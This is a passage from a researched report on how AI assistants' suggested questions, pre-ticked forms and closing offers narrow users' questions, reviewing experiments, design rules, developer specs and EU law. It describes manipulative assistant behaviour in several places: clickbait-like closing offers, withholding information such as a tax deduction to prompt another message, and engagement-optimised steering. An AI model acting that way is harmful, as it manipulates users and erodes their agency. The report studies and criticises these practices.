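They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked the previous 20 days of browsing to screen out people who hardly used Google or used the computer mainly for surveys. It then randomly assigned each person to keep the overviews, lose them, or have every search go to Google's AI Mode. The trial lasted two weeks per person, and participants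 got a bonus if they kept the extension installed.

When the extension hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people who kept or lost the overviews said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. This matters because people who realise something is missing may look for it.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups on only the searches that triggered an overview, about 42% of the total. On these searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 outside links with the overview and 0.61 without it, so the overview reduced clicks by about 38%. The remaining searches served as a check because the extension had nothing to hide on them, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66).

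Forcing people into AI Mode worked less well. Many more of them left the study, and some installed other extensions to get round the change. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than those who left, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode comparison as exploratory.

Without random assignment, similar data can suggest the opposite effect. Gholami and colleagues also used an extension to record browsing, but didn't control who saw overviews. When people used a search engine and no chatbot, they visited an average of 17.2 websites in sessions with an overview and 12.1 in sessions without one. As Gholami and colleagues note, Google tends to show overviews for complex questions, and people with complex questions visit more sites anyway. They also counted every site in the session, while Agarwal and Sen counted clicks from the results page. The two findings could both be accurate, but only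 the experiment shows what the overviews caused.

An assistant also tends to choose when to show a menu, so comparing conversations with and without one would have the same problem. An extension could hide Perplexity's related questions from half the volunteers while still recording them. For other volunteers, it could shuffle the questions, or replace them and send the new text when someone clicks. The researcher should base the main comparison on the first menu in each conversation, because once some people have seen a menu and others haven't, their conversations and later menus diverge.

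Some forms of menu are harder to remove. An extension can untick the answers on a shopping form, but if it hides a clarifying question that an agent is waiting on, the user has nothing to reply to. It can also hide a closing offer from the screen, but the offer stays in the model's record of the conversation. A user who then types "yes, thanks" to end the conversation might accept the hidden offer by mistake and get a price comparison.

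Such a study also needs enough people. If its groups were as large as those that kept or lost the overviews (396 and 374 people), with one conversation per person, a researcher could reliably detect a fall in unlisted questions from 18% to about 11%, but not to 15%. Desktop volunteers may also differ from people who use an assistant's phone app, which a browser extension can't monitor. The extension would read private conversations, perhaps about health, so volunteers need to know exactly what it records.

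### Effects that take months

A short test could miss changes in how people respond to suggestions. They may click a new menu out of curiosity and ignore it a week later, or they may gradually stop thinking of their own questions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities know about this problem. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and the specialists agreed that novelty effects are common.

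They also agreed that an effect seldom changes direction. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. The exceptions often involved the quality of what people saw. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often.

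Teasing closing offers are a lot like clickbait, so a test that counts replies for two weeks could easily favour an offer that drives people away within a year. But these platforms measured activity, not the range of questions people asked, so we can't tell from their experience whether the narrowing of that range grows or fades. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment.

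Running a test for longer doesn't by itself show that users have changed. If people with the menu still ask fewer unlisted questions after three months, the cause might be the menu in front of them rather than a learned habit. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separates these causes. After showing two groups different advertising for months, Google shows both groups the same advertising. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier.

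For the sleep menu, the designer would remove the menu for everyone after three months and see what they typed. If former menu users asked about fewer subjects than people who had never had the menu, they would seem to have lost the habit of thinking of questions. If they asked about more, they would have learned something from the menu. The designer should also compare how many people in each group stopped using the assistant, because users who have unusual questions could get annoyed with the menu and quit before the final measurement.

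This method gives no result until the end. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore add another group. Its members normally see the old version, but each day a new random sample of them sees the new one. On any day, a designer could compare people who have had the menu for weeks with people who have it only that day. Both see the same menu, so a growing difference between them shows that long exposure is changing what people ask.

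Google learned from such studies that people click fewer ads after seeing poor ones, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short test might have favored showing more ads, since the drop in clicks took time to appear.

### Simulated users

A language model playing the user can try a thousand menus overnight, whereas a human test needs 9,600 people. But the model may not react to a menu as people do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on changes in survey wording that are known to affect people. The models generally didn't react in the same way, especially those trained on human feedback, the method that makes a model behave like a helpful assistant.

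That research is old, but later results also give reasons for caution. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models with people who had read the start of an AI's answer and had to choose between relying on it and looking the answer up. The most accurate model missed the human rate of reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged how much reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

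The choice of model to simulate users also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested shopping assistants with simulated customers and found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. An error of that size would hide the fall from 18% to 15%.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It gave simulated users profiles based on people's backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulated users' ratings of assistants for maths tutoring and document writing correlated at 0.7 with human ratings. A simulation can therefore be useful for ranking assistants and still give a wrong estimate of the size of a particular effect.

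Testing on a model instead of people can also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A designer who tested two equally good menus on a model might well conclude that one was better.

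Hullman and colleagues see two sound uses for simulation. The first is exploratory work, such as finding confusing options and deciding which menus to test on people. The second is combining a large simulated sample with a smaller human one and correcting for the difference between them. If 9% of simulated users but only 6% of people ask about cost when shown the same menus, the researcher subtracts 3 points from the simulated result for cases without human data. The people used for the correction must resemble the menu's intended users, and the method saves little human testing if the model predicts their behavior poorly.

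Displacement is especially hard to simulate. A person arrives with half-formed concerns that a menu might push out of mind, while a simulated user has only the concerns that come from its instructions or its model. A simulated user told to care about cost may well ask about it whatever the menu offers, and one that isn't told may have no question about cost to displace.

### Telling welcome steering from unwelcome

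The 21% in the worked example includes both people who discovered a subject they needed and people who lost the question they came with. Ratings won't reliably distinguish the two groups. Agarwal and Sen found that removing AI Overviews changed what people clicked but made no meaningful difference to how satisfied they were with Google. High ratings can even be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that were flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. One possible explanation, noted in the paper, is that some people do want to defer to an assistant.

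A more direct check is to ask some users, before they see an answer, what they hope to find out. Suppose 50 people in each group write that they want to know what treatment costs. If 40 learn this in the group without the menu and only 25 in the group with it, the menu has kept 15 people from learning something they wanted to know. Writing a question down may help people keep it in mind, so the researcher should ask only a random half of each group and check whether the other half behaves differently. This method detects lost questions but misses useful new ones that the menu prompted. To measure those, the researcher could ask people a few weeks later whether the answer led to anything, such as a test for apnoea.

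Another approach is to examine how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. "Loud snoring can be a sign of a treatable illness" gives the user a reason to ask about medical causes, while "Most people miss this one sign" only provokes curiosity. A designer could test the difference by telling some users how the software chose the options. If users stop clicking a suggestion once they learn that the software shows it because it gets clicks, they probably hadn't chosen it for its content. But menus often list options without giving reasons, so many options fall between the two categories.

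*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a standard for judging influence that doesn't require deciding in advance which direction is good. It compares the effect of talking to an assistant with the effect of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens gives its views on some policies, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then gives its views again. If people accept this as a fair way to change minds, an assistant that shifts opinions in the same direction as the poll is less worrying than one that shifts them in a different direction.

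Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models. Three quarters discussed policies covered in earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, average views tended to shift in the same direction after the policy conversations as they had in the polls, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern. But the polls had brought people's views closer together, and after the policy conversations views were slightly further apart. That increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. An assistant could therefore match the average effect of deliberation without helping people with opposing views agree.

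A similar standard for the sleep menu would need a panel of people who sleep badly. They would read balanced material, talk to one another, and question doctors and perhaps a pharmacist. The researcher would then ask which questions they wish they had asked at the start. Asking what they still want to know wouldn't work, because the discussion would already have answered their most important questions.

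If the panel ranked medical causes and cost highest, the menu in the worked example would do only partly well. It moved users slightly towards medical causes (from 120 to 140 per 1,000) but away from cost (from 60 to 28), and it moved them most towards habits and medication. The panel's ranking would let designers judge a large effect on users' questions by its direction as well as its size.

Whoever writes a panel's briefing material influences the panel, just as whoever writes the menu influences its users. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem with deliberative polls and warn against training models to match the results, since an assistant may sometimes have good reason to lead people elsewhere. A panel's priorities are also only an average. If two members in a hundred work nights, "night shifts" will rank low, though it may be the most useful question on the list for those two.

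## Design rules that would limit narrowing

In the worked example, the usual menu more than halved the number of people who asked next about cost. The designer could remove the menu, but then a beginner who would have learned about sleep apnoea from it might never ask about the condition. The nine rules in the table keep the menu and are meant to protect the questions it displaces. Several of them apply findings from surveys or other settings, so a designer should test them against a group that sees no menu before relying on them.

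| Rule | Where the evidence comes from | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first where a reasonable answer exists | Assistants, though no test counted lost questions | Sample requests that have a fair general answer and count the first replies that withhold it |
| Ask openly before listing options | Mostly surveys | Count how often the list appeared before users could reply in their own words |
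| Make the text field as prominent as the buttons | Inferred from surveys | Compare their size and position on a small phone, and check that typing needs no extra tap |
| Include a suggestion from outside the current line of inquiry | Assistants, for reminders that name no subject | Ask someone who hasn't seen the menu's purpose to sort the options by subject |
| Shuffle options that have no natural order | Surveys | In 1,000 displays of three options, each should come first about 333 times, give or take 30 |
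| Leave answers unselected, or state the assumption in words | Defaults in other settings | Submit an untouched form and see what the assistant then treats as fact |
| Label paid questions | Search engines | Show people the menu and ask which question someone paid for |
| Do not reward clicks alone | Assistants | Read the training objective and the criteria for releasing a new version |
| Let users turn menus off | No direct test | Turn them off, start a new conversation on another device, and look for menus and closing offers |

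### Answering and asking

If an assistant answers first, users can decide what their next message is about. In the health trial by Sayres and colleagues, people instead often used their messages to reply to the assistant's questions.

The rule applies when at least part of the answer would be the same whatever the user replied, such as the normal range of platelets. Cloudscape Design System advises designers to collect details first for high-impact decisions or when confidence is low, and otherwise to start with an answer and refine it. A question about a drug dose is one where the details should come first.

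The drawbacks of answering first are that a general answer can be long and can itself steer people. If three paragraphs of it are about sleeping pills, many users will ask about pills next, with or without a menu. The designer therefore has to check which subjects the answer covers as well as which ones the menu lists.

When the assistant does need to ask something, an open question lets people say what they have in mind before a list replaces it. Pew Research Center puts open questions before lists in its surveys for the same reason. The nearest test on an assistant is Chen and Gero's (2026) *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, which studied design friction, the practice of deliberately making a tool slower or harder to use so that people stay involved.

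Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one with ordinary ChatGPT, one with no AI, and six with chatbots that each had a different constraint. User Echo made people write their own tentative response before the model replied. Elenchus answered only with questions. A third chatbot rejected prompts shorter than 20 words, and a fourth gave one sentence at a time. The last two hid the model's text unless people held down four keys or kept resetting a 15-second timer.

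All six constraints raised people's sense that the writing was their own, but they also raised workload and task time. Ownership averaged 2.0 out of 5 with ordinary ChatGPT, about 3.0 with User Echo and 4.25 with Elenchus. Elenchus also raised the share of their own text that people could recall later from 0.38 to 0.78, but it added about three minutes to an average task time of 3.15 minutes. With every constraint, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI.

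Of the six constraints, User Echo is the closest to asking an open question before showing a list. It increased frustration less than a third as much as the 20-word minimum did, and people often used the extra step to state their own position. One participant wrote down what they knew about the benefits of space exploration, then asked the model for a summary that used their words. But User Echo was the only constraint that didn't improve recall. The study measured writing rather than the range of questions people ask, so it supports the rule only indirectly.

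It also shows how such a rule can fail. One participant met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the model's earlier text back into the prompt. A designer who makes the open question compulsory, or sets a minimum length, will probably get similar padding.

Many people won't write much even when they have a reason to. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), 297 people used an AI to write briefs, with a bonus for the best ones. On the second task, 40% wrote prompts that met the researchers' criterion for copying the task's text. A sensible compromise is to ask the open question first and keep the list one tap away, or to show it after a short reply such as "just badly".

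Some clarifying questions don't need an open-ended stage. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) describes a smart-home reminder assistant that always asked whether to remind the user "just this once, or every time?" The two answers cover nearly every case, and users understood them easily. Choosing what should trigger a reminder was harder. In an early version, it came up late that the system couldn't detect the event a user wanted, and the user had to settle for a reminder at a fixed time. Asking earlier about the triggers the system could detect fixed this. When software can do only a few things, listing them shows the user what is possible, which an open question doesn't do.

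### Writing the list

A text field does little good if people think the buttons are the only permitted answers. A team could follow Cloudscape's advice to prefer predefined choices, keep the text box within reach and let people skip or exit at each step, and still put five large buttons above a thin grey box, which might give people that impression.

One way to make the text box more prominent is to treat each suggestion as a draft. In *PromptHelper* (Kim, Teleki and Caverlee, 2026), suggestions sit in a side panel that stays closed until the user opens it. Users copy a suggestion into the text box, where they can edit it. Many suggestions contain alternatives in brackets, so users have to choose one or write something else.

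Kim and colleagues gave 32 people four ten-minute writing tasks, two with PromptHelper and two without. People rated their ability to explore ideas about two thirds of a point higher on a seven-point scale when they used PromptHelper. They also felt more able to express themselves in academic writing, but the difference was unclear in creative writing. Neither their workload nor their sense that the result was worth the effort changed noticeably.

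Most participants said they changed the suggestions or used them only for inspiration. One copied them word for word to avoid confusing the AI, which suggests that some users treat ready-made wording as the correct way to address it. The study measured how much people felt they had explored, not what they asked. Someone could feel they had explored widely while following only PromptHelper's suggestions, so the result can't show whether the panel reduces narrowing.

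The rule about outside suggestions has somewhat better support, because Singh and colleagues tested such reminders in their search assistant, MetaCues. The reminders mention overlooked perspectives and tell people to check the cited sources or ask a follow-up, but they never propose a search. The first appears at the start and the second after the first query. Others follow every two or three minutes, once the user has paused for three seconds. The researchers wrote the reminders in advance because the model's were too uneven in quality.

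To measure how widely people searched, they turned each query into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the lists for each person and calculated how far that person's queries were, on average, from the middle:

D = (1/n) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, c))

Here vᵢ is a query, c is the person's average query and n is the number of queries. D is 0 if all the queries mean the same thing. For queries about music in exams, D averaged 0.34 with the reminders and 0.28 without them. For queries about the social media ban, the averages were 0.26 and 0.23.

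Even the clearer result, on music in exams, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so this is modest evidence that reminders widen what people ask. Singh and colleagues haven't yet reported whether people learned more. The reminders raised people's confidence, and if they did so without improving knowledge, they could discourage further questions.

Ready-made suggestions can also go beyond what the user has been asking about, as the Alibaba prompt from Sun and colleagues requires once a shopper's request is specific. The rule is meant for people like a user who has asked three increasingly detailed questions about one sleeping pill. A broader suggestion for that user might be about treatments that don't involve pills.

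A suggested follow-up could also challenge the answer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots rarely present their answers as open to dispute, and that offering several next steps can create an "illusion of high user agency" while hiding the option of disagreeing. Suggesting "When would this advice be wrong for me?" would make that option visible.

Suggestions from outside the user's topic take up space and are often irrelevant. One PromptHelper user had to think hard about whether to use the few that were slightly off topic. One such suggestion among three or four seems a reasonable limit, though nobody appears to have tested that proportion.

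Shuffling costs nothing to build, but it suits suggested follow-ups better than clarifying questions, where the likeliest meaning should usually come first.

Leaving every answer unselected gives the user more work, especially on a form with four or five questions. The assistant can instead drop the form and state its assumptions: "I've assumed you run on roads and have no fixed budget. Tell me if that's wrong." Users may still accept a wrong assumption because they take it as advice, but they haven't submitted it as their own answer, and the assistant can explain it alongside.

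*Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026) found support for both halves of this approach among students. Having to keep adjusting settings by hand interrupted their conversations, while suggestions they could choose to confirm seemed to give them control with less effort. They also responded better when a "Why?" label let them see the reason for a change. A shopping assistant could use the same label to show whether an assumption came from the user's message, memory or a guess about buyers in general.

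### Payment, training and the off switch

A label on a paid question should remain after the click. Once someone picks a sponsored question, it usually appears in the conversation as their own message, so without a label, a user who rereads the conversation later couldn't tell that a company had paid for it. Warnings on the biased search engine reduced the shift in votes but didn't eliminate it, so an assistant should also keep paid questions separate from ordinary ones and show no more of them than it needs to. A label that people notice will probably put some of them off clicking, which would reduce revenue.

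The rule about clicks matters more as people accept more suggestions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses about 825,000 exchanges from 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. Users followed a direction the model had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and did not follow one it had proposed in another 24.6%, so they took up about 43% of its proposals. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one proposal rose from about 11% to almost 50% between December 2022 and January 2026.

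A company that rewarded uptake would count this rise as a success, but the figures include people who would have asked the same thing anyway. Longer conversations could also explain part of the rise, since they give users more chances to accept an offer. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and a language model classified their exchanges.

Rewarding something besides clicks doesn't have to reduce clicks. When Baidu trained its model to prefer the more varied of two menus of suggestions that were equally likely to be clicked, clicks rose slightly. Deciding what to reward is harder. A designer could give credit when a suggestion leads to a subject that the user later says was useful, and take it away when users stop asking about subjects they had named at the start. Both require follow-up that companies seldom do for suggested questions.

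An off switch is easy to build and few people would object to it, but people may switch off what helps them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* warns that people will probably decline an optional tool that feels less helpful, because its benefits appear only when the task is done. Someone annoyed by closing offers might turn everything off and lose the suggestion about apnoea too. Separate switches for closing offers, suggested follow-ups and forms would reduce that risk. Anything that affects safety should be in the answer, where a switch can't remove it.

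### What developers' documents promise

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

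According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed, which is close to answering first. The Spec also allows the model to raise things a user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what someone might choose as "a decision the user has already made".

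The ChatGPT shopping forms that Rankscale collected about a week before the update fit badly with that sentence. Each pre-ticked answer was a prediction that became the user's decision if they submitted the form unchanged. Stating the assumption in words would fit the Spec better.

Earlier versions of the Spec contained related promises. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote of "avoiding steering users with an agenda", and in a passage on risks in the October version it told the assistant to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" when unsure of someone's goals (OpenAI, 2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec drops most of the old style rules. That probably leaves details such as the wording of a closing offer more to training and the model's judgement.

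Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on character than on rules. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also says Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Claude would plainly break that rule if it held back a tax deduction and offered to reveal it at the end of an answer, just to get the user to send another message. On long tasks, the constitution says Claude should try to avoid the delay of stopping for an answer, for example by asking while it keeps working or by making its choices clear and reversible.

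Both documents describe how a model should behave, so they should cover a closing offer, which the model writes as part of its answer, and probably a form that the model decides to add. It is less clear that they cover a row of follow-ups from a separate model trained on clicks, or a layout that makes the text box hard to see. Cloudscape covers layout, but as advice to designers, and it doesn't address the order of options or whether any are preselected. None of the three includes a number that outsiders could check, such as the share of forms that reach users with nothing preselected.

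### What EU law covers

The European Union has several laws on manipulative design, but they cover assistants unevenly. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair free and informed decisions. It has applied to platforms in general since February 2024. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, as a social network does, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition well. If regulators treated an assistant's search function as a very large search engine, its owner would have to assess and reduce certain risks, but Article 25 covers only platforms.

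The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A menu of suggested questions that draws people away from asking about cost would seldom meet that test. A menu that steered people with a dangerous condition away from asking about it might meet the test, if the technique was deceptive.

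The rule on labels has its firmest legal basis in consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they use a chatbot. It forbids disguised advertising and specifically bans search results that don't disclose paid placement. An unlabeled sponsored follow-up would be hard to defend under the directive.

Shuffling suggestions has a precedent in the choice screens that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires large technology companies to show. Since March 2024, these companies have had to let people in the EU choose a browser or search engine on their devices, and Apple and Google list the options in random order. The Act can also regulate virtual assistants, but a choice screen would only help people choose an assistant, which could still list its own suggestions in any order.

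The European Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at manipulative design, at the end of 2026. The proposal would have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so designers can't rely on it when deciding how a menu should look.

### When to relax the rules

Several of these rules make assistants harder to use for the people menus help most. Beginners may not know what to ask. On a phone, typing is slow and people skip open questions more often. For someone who has a tremor or types by moving their eyes, a list of four answers can save minutes of effort.

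*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) offers some support for the objection. It studied 28 people, in two groups, who were browsing with only a vague idea of what they wanted. Participants in the first group had to start the conversation with a chatbot, while in the second group the chatbot spoke first. The second group rated their effort lower, at 2.7 out of 7 compared with 4.5, and felt no less in control.

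The variety of content also grew more when the chatbot started the conversation, by 1.24 bits of entropy compared with 0.43 bits in the other group. Each extra bit doubles the effective number of content types, so that number grew by a factor of about 2.4 when the chatbot started, compared with 1.3 in the other group. But the researchers had designed the chatbot to bring up content that people rarely saw. Software that starts conversations to get clicks could save just as much effort and reduce variety.

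A designer can relax some rules for these users and keep the others. On a phone, the list can appear immediately, with the open question and a microphone button, since a larger text box doesn't help someone who finds typing hard. But the options should still start unticked, and "something else" should be as easy to select as the rest. People who use a keyboard or screen reader need to reach every option in a predictable order, according to Cloudscape's accessibility guidance. Software should therefore shuffle the options only once, when it first shows the menu.

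How much an assistant should ask also depends on the subject. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people in the United States saw a user's message with a direct answer and two questions as possible replies. They were most receptive to follow-up questions on requests for advice, on dilemmas, and on creative work and research. The results may overstate their patience, because they were judging written messages rather than waiting for an answer of their own. Still, it makes sense to ask more when someone is deciding whether to leave a job than when they want to convert pounds to kilograms.

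An expert with a precise request may be better off without a menu of suggestions, because suggestions could displace more of an expert's own questions than a novice's and would teach the expert less. The assistant can't always recognise an expert, but it can stop showing suggestions to someone who has typed three specific questions in a row and ignored every suggestion.

Designers should make the fewest exceptions to the rule that answers start unselected. A beginner who sees four unticked price bands and a note on what most people pay gets the same guidance as one who sees the middle band already ticked, but still has to choose.

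### The sleep menu, rewritten

The original assistant answered "I sleep badly, what should I do?" with general advice and three suggestions. A version that follows the rules could look like this.

| Part of the screen | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | General advice | Shorter general advice, plus a warning not to drive when sleepy and a line saying that loud snoring, or tiredness after a full night, is a reason to see a doctor about sleep apnoea |
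| Open question | None | "Is anything unusual about your days or nights?" |
| Text field | Under the suggestions | Directly under the question, as large as any button, with a microphone |
| Suggestions | Medication; habits; medical causes | "Which habits could be keeping me awake?"; "What medical problems can cause this?"; "What are the benefits and risks of sleeping pills?"; "What does treatment cost?" |
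| Order | Fixed | Random for each user |
| Controls | None | "Something else" and "Hide suggestions" |

On a computer, the four suggestions stay hidden under a button marked "Show some questions" until the user replies or opens them. On a phone, or for anyone who has turned on accessibility settings, they appear immediately. None is selected in advance. If the company allowed a sponsored question on a health subject, it would go in a separate, labelled box.

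The warning about driving has moved into the answer because few people would think to ask about it and everyone who sleeps badly should see it. The answer also explains apnoea for a similar reason, which lets the suggestion about medical problems stay broad. People who have just read about apnoea may still be slower to think of restless legs.

The question about pills now covers risks as well as benefits, so a user who clicks it should get both sides. "What does treatment cost?" is the non-medical suggestion. It would probably bring back many of the cost questions that the old menu displaced, and it also shows users that the assistant deals with more than medicine.

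The rewritten menu still has no option for night shifts or a new baby. Adding both would lengthen the list for everyone and still leave out people who share a bed with a snorer or have just moved to a noisy street. The open question is meant to catch all of them. If someone replies "I work nights", the assistant should replace its suggestions as well as its advice. It could offer questions about sleeping during the day and when to eat. The outside suggestion could be about asking an employer for different shifts.

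When the suggestions are hidden behind a button, some beginners will neither answer the open question nor press the button, and they will leave with only the general advice. A designer can find out how many by showing the list at once to a random half of computer users, and by keeping a separate group that gets no list. If hiding the list preserves more questions about unlisted subjects but far fewer people ask anything at all, showing it at once may be the better choice for this subject.
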